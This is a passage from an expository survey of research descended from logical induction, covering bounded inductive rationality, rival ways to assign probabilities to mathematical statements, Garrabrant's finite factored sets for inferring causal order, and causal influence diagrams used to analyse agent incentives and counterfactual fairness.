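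### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), presented at the 2023 TARK conference, came closest to fulfilling Soares's hope for a theory of bounded rationality. It considers an agent that faces a series of decisions and cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. Suppose one option always pays 0.4 and the other pays the value of a distant binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly, which is useless advice if the calculation would take too long.

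The standard theory can also contradict itself when a payoff depends on the agent's own program. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between option A, which pays 1/2, and option B, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every consequence of its beliefs would know its own choice. If it knew that it would choose A, B would be worth 1, so it would choose B. If it knew that it would choose B, B would be worth 0, so it would choose A.

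Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that the agent learn from experience. In each round $t$, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward it will get as $e_t$, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It also considers a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.

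The agent must meet two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

It must also have a reason for ignoring any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. To get one, the agent tests the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some set of rounds $M$, and keeps a record of how the rewards compared with the promises $h_t$:

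$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t - h_t).$$

The agent may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if this record falls without bound over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. An agent that satisfies both conditions is a boundedly rational inductive agent.

The choice between 0.4 and a digit of π shows how the conditions work together, assuming that half the digits are 1s and that the agent can't predict them.

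| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward when tested | Expected record after 1,000 tests | May the agent reject it forever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | no |
| Take the digit | 0.49 | 0.50 | +10 | no |
| Take the digit | 0.60 | 0.50 | −100 | yes |

Since the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis that promises 0.49, its own estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the estimate must approach 0.5 or more. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must earn 0.5 on average, which requires taking the digit in almost every round. If the sure payment were 0.7, the same reasoning would lead it to take the payment. The offer with options A and B also stops being paradoxical. The hypothesis "choose A and expect 1/2" always keeps its promise, so the agent must earn at least 1/2 on average, which requires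 choosing A nearly always.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. Small allowances let every hypothesis bid again from time to time, but the total allowance per round shrinks to zero, so the agent's average overestimate also shrinks to zero. The agent must have more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but only slightly more.

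Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even though each cares only about the current round. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, with a lone defector getting 1, a lone cooperator getting 0, and each player getting 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. Each agent must sometimes test the hypothesis "defect and expect 1". If the other player happens to defect in the same rounds, the tests yield only 0.25, the hypothesis's record falls, and both players can go back to cooperating. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem of this kind: two such agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. The theorem doesn't show that cooperation is likely, since mutual defection is also a stable outcome.

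The design resembles a logical inductor in that efficient programs stake limited wealth on their predictions and lose influence when they predict badly. Oesterheld and colleagues write that their work was "in part inspired" by Garrabrant and colleagues, but they didn't use a logical inductor. Garrabrant had shown in 2017 why an agent can't simply take its probabilities from a logical inductor and choose the option with the highest expected reward. If the agent never takes an option, it never learns what reward it would have received, so its probabilities about that option may be useless. Occasional random choices would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not think a theory of rationality should require them.

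Their proofs use their own definitions and don't depend on any theorem about logical inductors. They conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors with some added randomness, and they ask whether a stronger version of their condition would make the agents' estimates obey the laws of probability, as a logical inductor's do. An answer to either question might use logical induction more directly.

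### Rival ways to assign odds to mathematics

Other researchers working on uncertainty about mathematics have mainly tried to improve on logical induction or to distinguish their own approach from it. The most detailed response is *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), two computer scientists at the University of Warwick. They call logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and restate the whole algorithm, then explain why they want a different one.

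Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh complain that the market ignores much of the structure of the sentences it prices. Its definition of a plausible world respects "and", "or" and "not" but includes no connection between "7 has this property" and "some number has this property". They also object that the market takes a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic for granted. They would like an explanation of why anyone should trust that theory, ideally one in which theories earn trust by making money on the market. They add that the framework doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic.

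It is hard to do better, because a bet needs a time at which it pays out. Settling a bet on day $t$ by checking only the numbers up to $t$ can give the wrong answer every day. For example, it is false that there is a largest whole number, but the numbers up to $t$ always have a largest, $t$, so a bet on the claim would always appear to be winning. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable rule for valuing bets can converge to the truth for all sentences of arithmetic.

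Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh keep much of the design of a logical inductor but change what the traders buy. Their traders buy places in a game that the logician Jaakko Hintikka devised. Someone who holds a share of "there is an $x$ with property $P$" may exchange it for a share in a claim about particular values of $x$. Someone who holds a share of "every $x$ has property $P$" must accept particular values that an opponent chooses. The exchanges continue until the claim is simple enough to check. For example, someone who holds a share of "there is a largest whole number" has to name some candidates, the opponent names a bigger number, and the share is worth nothing. The price of a share measures how much traders would pay to play, which is not quite the probability that the sentence is true.

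*On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) has a much weaker connection. Huang, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted a theorem prover that starts with estimates of which statements are plausible and improves them through play. His method, also based on Hintikka's work, lists every description of the world that a logical language can express up to a certain level of detail, and spreads probability over the list. When the prover finds that a description is contradictory, it moves that description's probability to the others. To find the contradictory ones, two players take turns adding detail to a description until one of them challenges it. The lists are too long to use in practice. With a single relation, "less than", and descriptions involving two individuals, the list already has $2^{512}$ entries.

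Huang discusses logical induction in one paragraph of his survey of related work, and the rest of his paper does not depend on it. He says that it shares his aim of assigning probabilities without assuming that anyone knows all logical consequences, but that the two methods "take opposite approaches". Garrabrant and colleagues start with a market and prove that its prices converge to coherent probabilities, while Huang starts with a form of Bayesian updating that converges by design.

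Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, want something closer to what Corfield asked for. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies hypothetical algorithms that estimate a quantity from arguments supplied to them. Its running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no further information, the algorithm should estimate each digit as 4.5, which gives a sum of $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. Given a proof that the digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, the estimate should become $5 + 19 \times 4.5 = 90.5$. Given proofs for all twenty digits, it should equal the true sum, 78.

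Christiano and colleagues argue that such an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its current estimate should equal its prediction of the estimate it would produce given more arguments. They tried two ways to make this precise and found serious difficulties with both, so the estimator remains a goal.

They mention logical induction to explain how their goal differs. A logical inductor gives more weight to programs that have predicted well, which they call inductive reasoning, whereas they want estimates that follow from the content of an argument. For example, to estimate how many primes there are in a certain stretch of very large numbers, a logical inductor might give more weight to a program that uses the formula $1/\ln N$ because its earlier answers were right. A heuristic estimator would use the same formula because someone had supplied the prime number theorem and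 an argument from it. Corfield drew much the same distinction between knowing that a guess is reliable and knowing the reasons for it.

### A philosophical paper that does without it

Philosophers of mathematics had reason to take an interest in logical induction, because assuming logical omniscience obstructs their own work. Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti (2022), in *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy*, tried to use probability to explain why one mathematical result can support another. Their main example is Pierre Deligne's 1970s proof of a statement in algebraic geometry that closely resembles the Riemann hypothesis. Several experts considered Deligne's proof some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, which was still open in 2022.

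They explain this through a third claim, that the two problems share a common ground. With some invented numbers, suppose that a common ground has a probability of 50%, and that the Riemann hypothesis is 90% likely if there is one and 50% likely if there isn't. The hypothesis then starts at 70%. If a theorem like Deligne's is twice as likely given a common ground, proving it raises the probability of a common ground to 2/3, and the probability of the Riemann hypothesis to

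$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5 \approx 77\%.$$

But logical omniscience rules out the initial 70% if the axioms of mathematics settle the hypothesis. Nappo and colleagues say that there is "no agreed-upon way" to solve this problem. They discuss Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal, which treats "$A$ implies $B$" as a separate fact that one can learn but still requires certainty about every tautology, however complicated. They also discuss Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal to apply probability only to a manageable set of sentences. Then they ask readers to set the problem aside and assume that a solution will turn up. They do not cite "Logical Induction", although it had been public for about six years.

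One omission is weak evidence about a whole literature, and logical induction would not have given them quite what they needed. Their calculation uses the laws of probability at the moment when Deligne's proof appears, but a logical inductor's prices are guaranteed to obey those laws exactly only in the limit. In the limit, the price of any provable statement is already 1, so an analogy can't raise it. Still, a paper that lists the known responses to logical omniscience could naturally have mentioned the most developed recent one, if only to explain why it doesn't help.

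### The four questions

Garrabrant and colleagues foresaw the most substantial of these developments. They had suggested replacing all-knowing reasoners in game theory and economics, and Soares named bounded rationality as a goal in the month the preprint appeared. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory is a step toward that goal. The rival methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements are not unplanned uses either, because they address the problem that logical induction was made to solve.

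The authors come from both inside and outside the original circle. Demski worked at MIRI, and Christiano, who had also helped write the FairBot paper, works on alignment. Huang and the two Warwick researchers list only university affiliations. The Warwick paper is the best sign of serious outside interest.

None of the results described here needed the theorems about logical inductors, though logical induction helped inspire the theory of bounded inductive rationality. Oesterheld and colleagues and the Warwick researchers adapted logical induction's idea of a market among efficient programs. Huang and Christiano and colleagues mentioned logical induction to contrast it with their own work.

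A few computer scientists have built on logical induction or proposed alternatives to it. Mathematicians received it favorably in 2016, but none of the later work described here came out of that reception. The philosophers who might have used it to justify assigning probabilities to conjectures still regarded that problem as unsolved in 2022.

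## Finite factored sets: inferring which variable came first

After developing logical induction, Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues considered using its probabilities to infer which mathematical facts depend on which others. The obvious tool, Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs, can sometimes recover an order of cause and effect from probabilities alone, but it works badly when some variables are exact functions of others, as mathematical facts often are. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) proposed an alternative without this weakness. It can sometimes be used to infer which of two variables came first from data on those two alone.

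### What causal graphs can infer

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. A rule called d-separation identifies which variables the graph makes independent of each other, either outright or given the values of certain other variables. To discover causes, a researcher works backward, looking for independences in the data and keeping only the graphs that match them. This assumes that every independence the graph implies holds in the data, and that the data contain no others. The second assumption, called faithfulness, rules out independences that exist only because some numbers happen to cancel.

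Suppose rain and a sprinkler on a timer both wet a lawn. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, but the lawn's wetness depends on both. If there are no hidden variables, the only graph that fits has arrows from rain and the sprinkler to the lawn. Other patterns don't determine the order. If $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then $A$ and $C$ are independent once we know $B$. But the same would be true if $C$ affected $A$ through $B$, or if $B$ affected both. With only two variables, Pearl's method never finds the order. If they are dependent, either could be the cause, or a third variable could affect both.

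The method also needs someone to choose the variables. Garrabrant's example is a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and therefore reasons about the wrong variables. One way to avoid this would be to consider every possible variable. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible pairs of answers, which can be sorted into groups in fifteen ways, each defining a variable. But many of these variables are functions of one another.

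*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one variable can be calculated from another, there may be no causal graph that exactly matches the independences in the data. Let $X$ be a list of temperature readings, $Y$ their average, and $W$ the average plus some random error. Once we know the average, the list gives no further information about $W$. The average also adds nothing once we know the list, because we can calculate it from the list. Any causal graph with both of these independences would also make $W$ independent of the list and the average together, which is false.

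Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming it doesn't arise. *Mask2Cause* (2026), which describes a method for finding causes in time series, assumes that no variable is an exact function of another. If one variable exactly copied another one step later, the data could not show which of the two a third variable depended on.

### Splitting a set into factors

Garrabrant begins with a set of possible outcomes instead of a list of variables. A partition divides the set into parts, with each outcome in exactly one part. Every partition defines a variable whose value is the part containing the actual outcome. For the set $\{0,1,2,3\}$, the partition $\{\{0,1\},\{2,3\}\}$ records whether a number is less than 2, and $\{\{0,2\},\{1,3\}\}$ records whether it is even or odd.

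A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each always leaves exactly one element in common. Size and parity form a factorization of $\{0,1,2,3\}$, because "large" and "even", for instance, leave only 2:

| | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 1 |
| Large | 2 | 3 |

The partitions in a factorization are its factors, and a finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

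A set with four elements has four factorizations. There are 24 ways to write the elements into a two-by-two grid. Swapping the rows, swapping the columns or exchanging rows with columns doesn't change the factorization, so each one appears in 8 grids, which gives $24/8 = 3$. The fourth has a single factor that puts every element in its own part. For six elements, there are 720 ways to fill a grid with two rows and three columns. Each factorization appears in 12 of these grids, because reordering the rows or columns doesn't change it. This gives $720/12 = 60$, and the factorization with a single factor makes 61. A set with a prime number of elements has only the single-factor factorization.

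In MIRI's 2021 talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant said that factorizations seemed extremely natural to him but did not seem to have been studied before. His evidence was that the sequence counting them was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which mathematicians use to check whether a sequence is known. The Bell numbers, which count partitions, are entry 110 of more than 300,000. His paper claims only that the sequence was missing, and reports that he added it in April 2021. Its absence is weak evidence that the concept was new. Mathematicians use products of sets constantly, and the first few counts take only a line or two of arithmetic, so perhaps nobody had thought the sequence worth submitting.

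### History, independence and time

The history of a variable $X$, written $h(X)$, is the smallest set of factors whose values determine $X$. In the grid of numbers, the history of "is it even?" contains only parity. The history of "is it 0 or 3?" contains both size and parity, because neither alone gives the answer.

Garrabrant defines two relations from histories. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and $X$ is strictly before $Y$ if the history of $Y$ contains all of the history of $X$ and something more:

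$$X \perp Y \iff h(X)\cap h(Y)=\varnothing, \qquad X<Y \iff h(X)\subsetneq h(Y).$$

Garrabrant's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, where a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. If the factors are the cells' starting states, the history of a cell after one step is a block of nine starting cells, and after two steps a block of 25. A cell after one step is before a cell after two steps if the first cell's block lies inside the second's. Cells far enough apart are orthogonal because their blocks don't overlap. He compares a history to the past light cone of an event in physics, the region from which a signal could have reached the event.

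"$X$ is before $Y$" means that if someone revealed the factors one at a time, in any order, $X$ would be settled no later than $Y$. This order concerns sources of randomness and need not match clock time.

Orthogonality given some other information needs a more careful definition, because learning something can link factors that were separate. Two coins tossed separately are independent, but if we learn that they landed the same way, we can infer either result from the other. The history of $X$ given an event is therefore the smallest set of factors such that the set determines $X$ when the event happens and the event doesn't link any factor in the set to one outside it. $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $W$ if, for every value of $W$, their histories given that value have no factor in common.

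Garrabrant's main theorem connects these definitions to probability. It considers every probability distribution in which the factors are independent of one another. $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $W$ if and only if, in all of these distributions and for all values $x$, $y$ and $w$,

$$P(x,w)\,P(y,w)=P(x,y,w)\,P(w).$$

This equation is the usual definition of independence given $W$, written so that it still makes sense when $P(w)=0$.

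One direction is easy, since variables that depend on separate independent sources must be independent. To prove the other direction, Garrabrant treats the probabilities of the parts of each factor as unknowns, so the probability of any event becomes a polynomial. If the independence equation holds for all distributions, it is an identity between polynomials. A polynomial splits into irreducible polynomials in essentially one way, and he uses this to show that no factor can belong to both histories.

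### Which bit came first?

Suppose a sender transmits a bit $X$, which is 1 with probability 0.3. A noisy channel flips the bit with probability 0.2, whatever its value. Let $Z$ be 1 if the channel flips the bit and 0 otherwise. The received bit $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of $X$ and $Z$ is 1, so

$$P(Y=1) = 0.3\times 0.8 + 0.7\times 0.2 = 0.38.$$

| $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
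| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |

Now suppose that someone finds a long record of $X$ and $Y$ and wants to know which bit was sent and which was received. The bits are dependent, because both are 1 with probability 0.24, whereas independence would make that probability $0.3\times 0.38 = 0.114$. With only these two variables, Pearl's method can detect the dependence but not which bit came first, because two different processes produce exactly the same joint probabilities. One sets $X$ first and then makes $Y$ equal to 1 with probability 0.8 if $X$ is 1 and 0.2 if $X$ is 0. The other first makes $Y$ equal to 1 with probability 0.38, and then makes $X$ equal to 1 with probability 12/19 if $Y$ is 1 and 3/31 if $Y$ is 0.

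Garrabrant also asks whether either bit is independent of $Z$, the variable that records whether the two bits differ, which anyone can calculate from the record. $X$ and $Z$ are independent, since both are 1 with probability 0.06, which equals $0.3\times 0.2$. $Y$ and $Z$ are not independent, because the bits differ about 37% of the time when $Y$ is 1 but only about 10% of the time when $Y$ is 0.

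The order follows in a few steps. Assume that the independence of $X$ and $Z$ reflects orthogonality.

1. $h(X)$ and $h(Z)$ have no factor in common, because $X$ and $Z$ are orthogonal.
2. $h(X)$ is contained in $h(Y)\cup h(Z)$, because $Y$ and $Z$ together determine $X$. By step 1, none of it lies in $h(Z)$, so $h(X)$ is contained in $h(Y)$.
3. $h(Z)$ is contained in $h(Y)$ too, by the same argument with $X$ and $Z$ exchanged.
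4. $h(Z)$ is not empty, because $Z$ is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. So $h(Y)$ contains at least one factor that is not in $h(X)$.

Therefore $X$ is strictly before $Y$. The proof covers every factored set that could underlie the data, including ones with hidden structure, so it doesn't assume that $X$ and $Z$ are the factors.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that $X$ and $Z$ are independent because of how the process works, not by numerical coincidence. The reversed process, with $Y$ first, also makes them independent, but only because its three probabilities have exactly the right values. If we change the probability that $Y$ is 1 from 0.38 to 0.5 and leave the other two alone, $X$ and $Z$ are both 1 with probability 0.048, but independence would require 0.085. In the original process, $X$ and $Z$ stay independent whatever the sender's probability and the channel's error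 rate are. Garrabrant's method therefore rules out the reversed process because its independence is a coincidence, just as Pearl's faithfulness assumption rules out graphs whose numbers happen to cancel.

The argument also assumes that nobody filtered the record, for instance by deleting some combinations of bits, and that the probabilities are known exactly. A real record is a sample, which can show only that $X$ and $Z$ are close to independent. The channel must also flip 0s and 1s at the same rate. If it flipped 25% of the 1s and 18% of the 0s, $X$ and $Z$ would be dependent and the proof would not apply.

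Pearl's method would reach the same answer if given $Z$ as a third variable, because $X$ and $Z$ are independent and $Y$ depends on both, the same pattern as the rain, the sprinkler and the lawn. Garrabrant's advance in this example is that his method treats $Z$ as a variable without anyone having to supply it. A researcher using causal graphs could add $Z$ by hand, but adding every variable that can be calculated from $X$ and $Y$ would bring back the problem of variables that are functions of one another.

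A second example in Garrabrant's paper adds a third bit, $W$, which depends on the first two only through $Y$. In Pearl's framework, the three bits alone would leave the order open, since $W$ could just as well be at the start of the chain. Garrabrant shows that $X$ came before $Y$ and $Y$ before $W$. He uses the facts that $X$ and $Z$ are independent, that $W$ is independent of each of them once we know $Y$, and that $Y$ doesn't fully determine $W$. Pearl's method treats the choice of variables as extra information, so it can also infer some orders that Garrabrant's cannot, as he acknowledged in the talk that MIRI published.

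Garrabrant also applies the result to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1955, about why some concepts seem more natural than others. Suppose a symbol is blue with probability 0.3 and otherwise green, and independently is a 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise a 0. The symbol is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Someone who grew up with these words could define blue as a bleen 0 or a grue 1, so we can't tell from the definitions alone which concept is more basic. The probabilities are the same as for the noisy channel, with colour as $X$, the digit as $Z$ and bleenness as $Y$. Colour therefore comes before bleenness, and Garrabrant suggests that this is part of what makes colour the better concept. This argument only works if colour and digit are independent.

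### What the founding paper left open

Garrabrant did not provide a practical way to apply this to data. His proofs start from a list of which variables are orthogonal and which are not, and he worked out the consequences by hand for his two examples. He did not know whether any program could always decide if a given order follows from a given list. A program could look for a factored set that fits the list but has a different order, and finding one would show that the given order does not follow. If it found none, a larger one might still exist, and Garrabrant had no upper limit on the size of the sets it would need to check. A program could also search for proofs like the one above, but he didn't know how to make that efficient.

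In 2023 a LessWrong forum user asked about using finite factored sets to learn causal variables from raw data. A researcher working on the framework replied, in *Using Finite Factored Sets for Causal Representation*, that he was writing up the question of decidability and would probably turn to efficient inference next.

The main theorem also covers only finite sets, and Garrabrant explained why it would fail in general. In an infinite row of coins, each with its own probability of heads, the events "every coin lands heads" and "every coin lands tails" both depend on all the coins, so they should not count as orthogonal. But the first event has positive probability only if coins far along the row are almost certain to land heads, and the second only if they are almost certain to land tails. At least one event therefore always has probability zero, which makes the two independent in every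 distribution.

The method can also fail in finite cases. If the sender's bit and the channel's flips were both fair coin tosses, then any two of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ would be independent. The independence of $X$ and $Z` would put $X$ before $Y$, and the independence of $Y$ and $Z$ would put $Y$ before $X$, but no factored set satisfies both. Garrabrant expected distributions like this one, with four equally likely outcomes, to appear often in logical induction, at least approximately. He called this a major obstacle to inferring an order among mathematical facts, which he had originally hoped to do.

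### Factored space models

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues restated the theory in 2024 in language closer to ordinary probability. They start with independent background variables and make every other variable a function of them, as Pearl's structural models do. Orthogonality becomes "structural independence", which is independence that follows from how the variables are generated and holds whatever probabilities the background variables have.

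The paper's example uses two fair coins. The first coin is independent of whether the two coins match, but only because the second coin is exactly fair. If the second landed heads 51% of the time, knowing how the first landed would slightly change the probability of a match. (The paper mistakenly makes the first coin unfair instead, which would leave this independence intact and make the second coin dependent on whether the coins match.) The two coins stay independent of each other however unfair they are, so only their independence is structural.

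Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to convert any causal graph over variables with finitely many values into a factored space. Each variable gets one background variable for every combination of values that its direct causes can take. If $X$ causes $Y$ and both are bits, there are three background variables: one for the value of $X$, one for the value $Y$ would have if $X$ were 0, and one for the value $Y$ would have if $X$ were 1. After the conversion, variables in the graph are structurally independent exactly when they are d-separated, and one variable is strictly before another exactly when the first is a direct or indirect cause of the second. The theorem that justifies d-separation therefore becomes a special case of Garrabrant's.

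The new framework covers more than graphs do because it drops the rule that caused trouble with the temperature readings. D-separation always satisfies that rule, but probabilistic independence and structural independence may not when one variable is a function of another.

Structural independence also differs from ordinary independence in that a variable independent of each of two others must be independent of the pair. If it shares no source of randomness with either one, it can't share one with the two together. Suppose someone encrypts a message by flipping each bit whose matching bit in a random key is 1. In the ordinary sense, the message is independent of the key and of the encrypted text, but the key and the text together reveal it. The message and the encrypted text are therefore structurally dependent, even though the text alone reveals nothing about the message.

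Garrabrant and colleagues also strengthened the main theorem. The original version requires independence in every distribution on the factored set, but they proved that independence throughout any small neighbourhood of distributions is enough. If two variables have overlapping histories but happen to be independent, some arbitrarily small change in the probabilities will make them dependent. This gives a precise reason to treat the reversed process in the channel example as a coincidence, though it doesn't rule out coincidences.

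Others worked on extending the theory beyond finite sets. *Countable Factored Spaces* generalized the definitions to infinitely many factors, and *The Fundamental Theorem for Measurable Factor Spaces* took up the main theorem for infinite sets. Matthias Mayer, who had found a more elegant proof of the theorem for the 2024 paper, then developed a general version in *A Theory of Structural Independence*. He starts from one probability distribution and considers only distributions that assign zero probability to every event that has zero probability under the first. He ends by inferring a causal direction in a toy setting, which he describes as a restatement of Garrabrant's two-bit example.

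### Use by other researchers

There is no known use of factored sets by causal-inference researchers outside the group that developed them, and no known test on real data. Unpublished code or an obscure application may exist, but the papers described here contain only theory and small invented examples. The IT University of Copenhagen lists the 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues as a preprint.

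The founding paper has "temporal inference" in its title, so if the method one day found the order of events in real data, that would be an intended use. The paper also lists physics, abstraction and the reasoning of agents as possible applications. Garrabrant was more excited about agents than about statistics, though he described the uses beyond data analysis mostly in outline. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces the problem of loops with a game of chess, in which my guess about your next move affects my move, which then affects yours. Garrabrant suggested that such loops might disappear if my rough model of your move counts as a separate variable that comes before my own move.

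MIRI supported the founding paper, and most of the later authors had ties to MIRI or to the forum discussions around it. Two of the 2024 paper's authors, Leon Lang and Holger Dell, list only university affiliations, but they helped present the theory rather than applying it to a problem of their own. Mathematicians elsewhere had a chance to use the theory. The Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory, hosts the slides of Garrabrant's talk, and its founders, David Spivak and Brendan Fong, asked questions during the talk.

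Without an application, it is hard to say whether any result outside the theory needs factored sets. The two-bit example does not need them, because Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens had already published a method in 2017 that tests the independence of functions of two binary variables, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. Causal-inference researchers also had methods for ordering a pair of variables by checking whether the noise is independent of the supposed cause, and in the channel example $Z$ is that noise. The older methods lack a general criterion for independence among any number of discrete variables and all their functions. Factored sets provide one, which is their real mathematical gain, and a problem with many such variables would be the place to show that it matters.

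Specialists don't seem to have built on the theory of finite factored sets. The difficulty it addresses still arises in practice, since *Mask2Cause* had to exclude exact functions by assumption five years after Garrabrant's paper. But analysing time series requires an algorithm that works on samples, and the theory doesn't yet offer one.

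## Causal influence diagrams: reading incentives from a graph, and their use in fairness

A causal influence diagram adds an agent with a goal to a known causal order. One can use the diagram to work out, often without any numbers, which facts the agent would benefit from knowing and which it would have reason to change. Scott Garrabrant designed finite factored sets for a different task, finding a causal order in data.

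### An agent inside a causal graph

A causal influence diagram has three types of node. Chance nodes represent facts about the world, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent the quantities the agent tries to maximize. The nodes are connected by arrows that never form a loop. Most arrows run from a cause to a direct effect, but an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

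The graph doesn't specify how strongly one variable affects another. A full model adds a probability table for every node except the decisions. The agent makes those using a policy, a rule for turning observations into decisions. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected total utility.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The right amount depends on the person's physical activity, which the system can't observe, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. The graph alone is enough to show that an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count would add nothing.

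Most of the underlying ideas are much older. Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966, and he and James Matheson described influence diagrams in 1984 as a tool for people facing difficult decisions. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended the diagrams to several agents in 2003, mainly to represent and solve games more efficiently. The arrows in these diagrams need not be causal. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter studied a causal version in the 1990s, but they required causal arrows only downstream of a decision.

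Decision analysts draw influence diagrams to help someone choose well. Everitt and his coauthors, then at DeepMind, required every arrow to be causal. They assumed that the agent, typically a trained machine learning system, would choose well, and used the diagram to predict what it would do. In their 2019 paper, they asked which variables an agent could have an incentive to observe and which to control. Everitt, Carey and colleagues developed these questions into four criteria in *Agent Incentives* (2021).

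### One diagram, four criteria

The main example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the later grade. The model observes the school and the student's gender. In this imaginary population, gender has no effect on grades. The model's utility is its accuracy.

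$$\text{race} \to \text{high school} \to \text{education} \to \text{grade} \to \text{accuracy}$$

$$\text{high school} \to \text{predicted grade} \leftarrow \text{gender}, \qquad \text{predicted grade} \to \text{accuracy}$$

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. The test uses d-separation, which means checking for open paths between variables, regardless of arrow direction. A known variable usually blocks any path through it. But where two arrows on the path meet, as those from the rain and the sprinkler do at the wetness of the lawn, the variable blocks the path unless we know it or something it affects. To test a variable, we add an arrow from it to the decision, treat the decision and all the other observations as known, and look for an open path from the variable to a utility node that the decision can affect.

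High school passes the test because the path through education to the grade is open. Race fails because its only path to the grade goes through high school, which is already an input to the model. Gender fails because it has no connection to the grade. Education and the grade itself pass, since a model given either as an input would predict better.

A variable has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would sometimes change the decision. One tests for this by deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that have no value of information, then looking for a directed path from the variable to the decision. Here the arrow from gender disappears, but the path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains. Suppose students from one school average 70 and students from another average 60. An accurate model predicts those averages,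 so if changing an applicant's race changed their school, the prediction would move by 10 points. The prediction responds to race even though adding race as an input would not make it more accurate.

This test needs the stronger requirement about arrows. Heckerman and Shachter's version allows an arrow from high school to race, since neither is downstream of the decision. Reversing the arrow this way could leave the probabilities unchanged, but race would no longer have a path to the prediction.

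A variable has *value of control* if the agent would benefit from choosing how that variable behaves. The test is to make the same deletion and look for a directed path from the variable to a utility node. Race, high school, education and grade all have such a path. For instance, if the model could send every applicant to the same school, grades might vary less and so be easier to predict.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable only if its decision can affect its utility through that variable. The test is whether the graph has a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. No fact about the students lies on such a path, because the model's predictions don't affect them. But if the university shows the predictions to teachers, who then give less attention to students with low predicted grades, this adds an arrow to the graph from the predicted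 grade to education. The model can then become more accurate by making its own predictions come true.

The results for the original diagram are:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
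| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |

If a criterion answers "no", the incentive is absent whatever the probabilities are, but a "yes" means only that the incentive exists for at least some probabilities that fit the graph. For example, if the two schools were equally good, race would have no response incentive, although the arrows would be the same. Everitt and colleagues proved both claims for all four criteria in diagrams with a single decision, so no test that uses only the graph can be sharper for those diagrams.

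### Incentives to treat people differently

The response incentive is directly connected to an existing definition of fairness. In 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had a sensitive attribute, such as the person's race, been different. They showed that a prediction can fail this standard only if the attribute is upstream of it. Both race and gender are upstream in the university's diagram, so this result doesn't rule out unfairness for either. Everitt and colleagues proved that *every* optimal policy is counterfactually unfair exactly when the sensitive attribute has a response incentive. An optimal model therefore may have to treat applicants differently by race but never needs to do so by gender.

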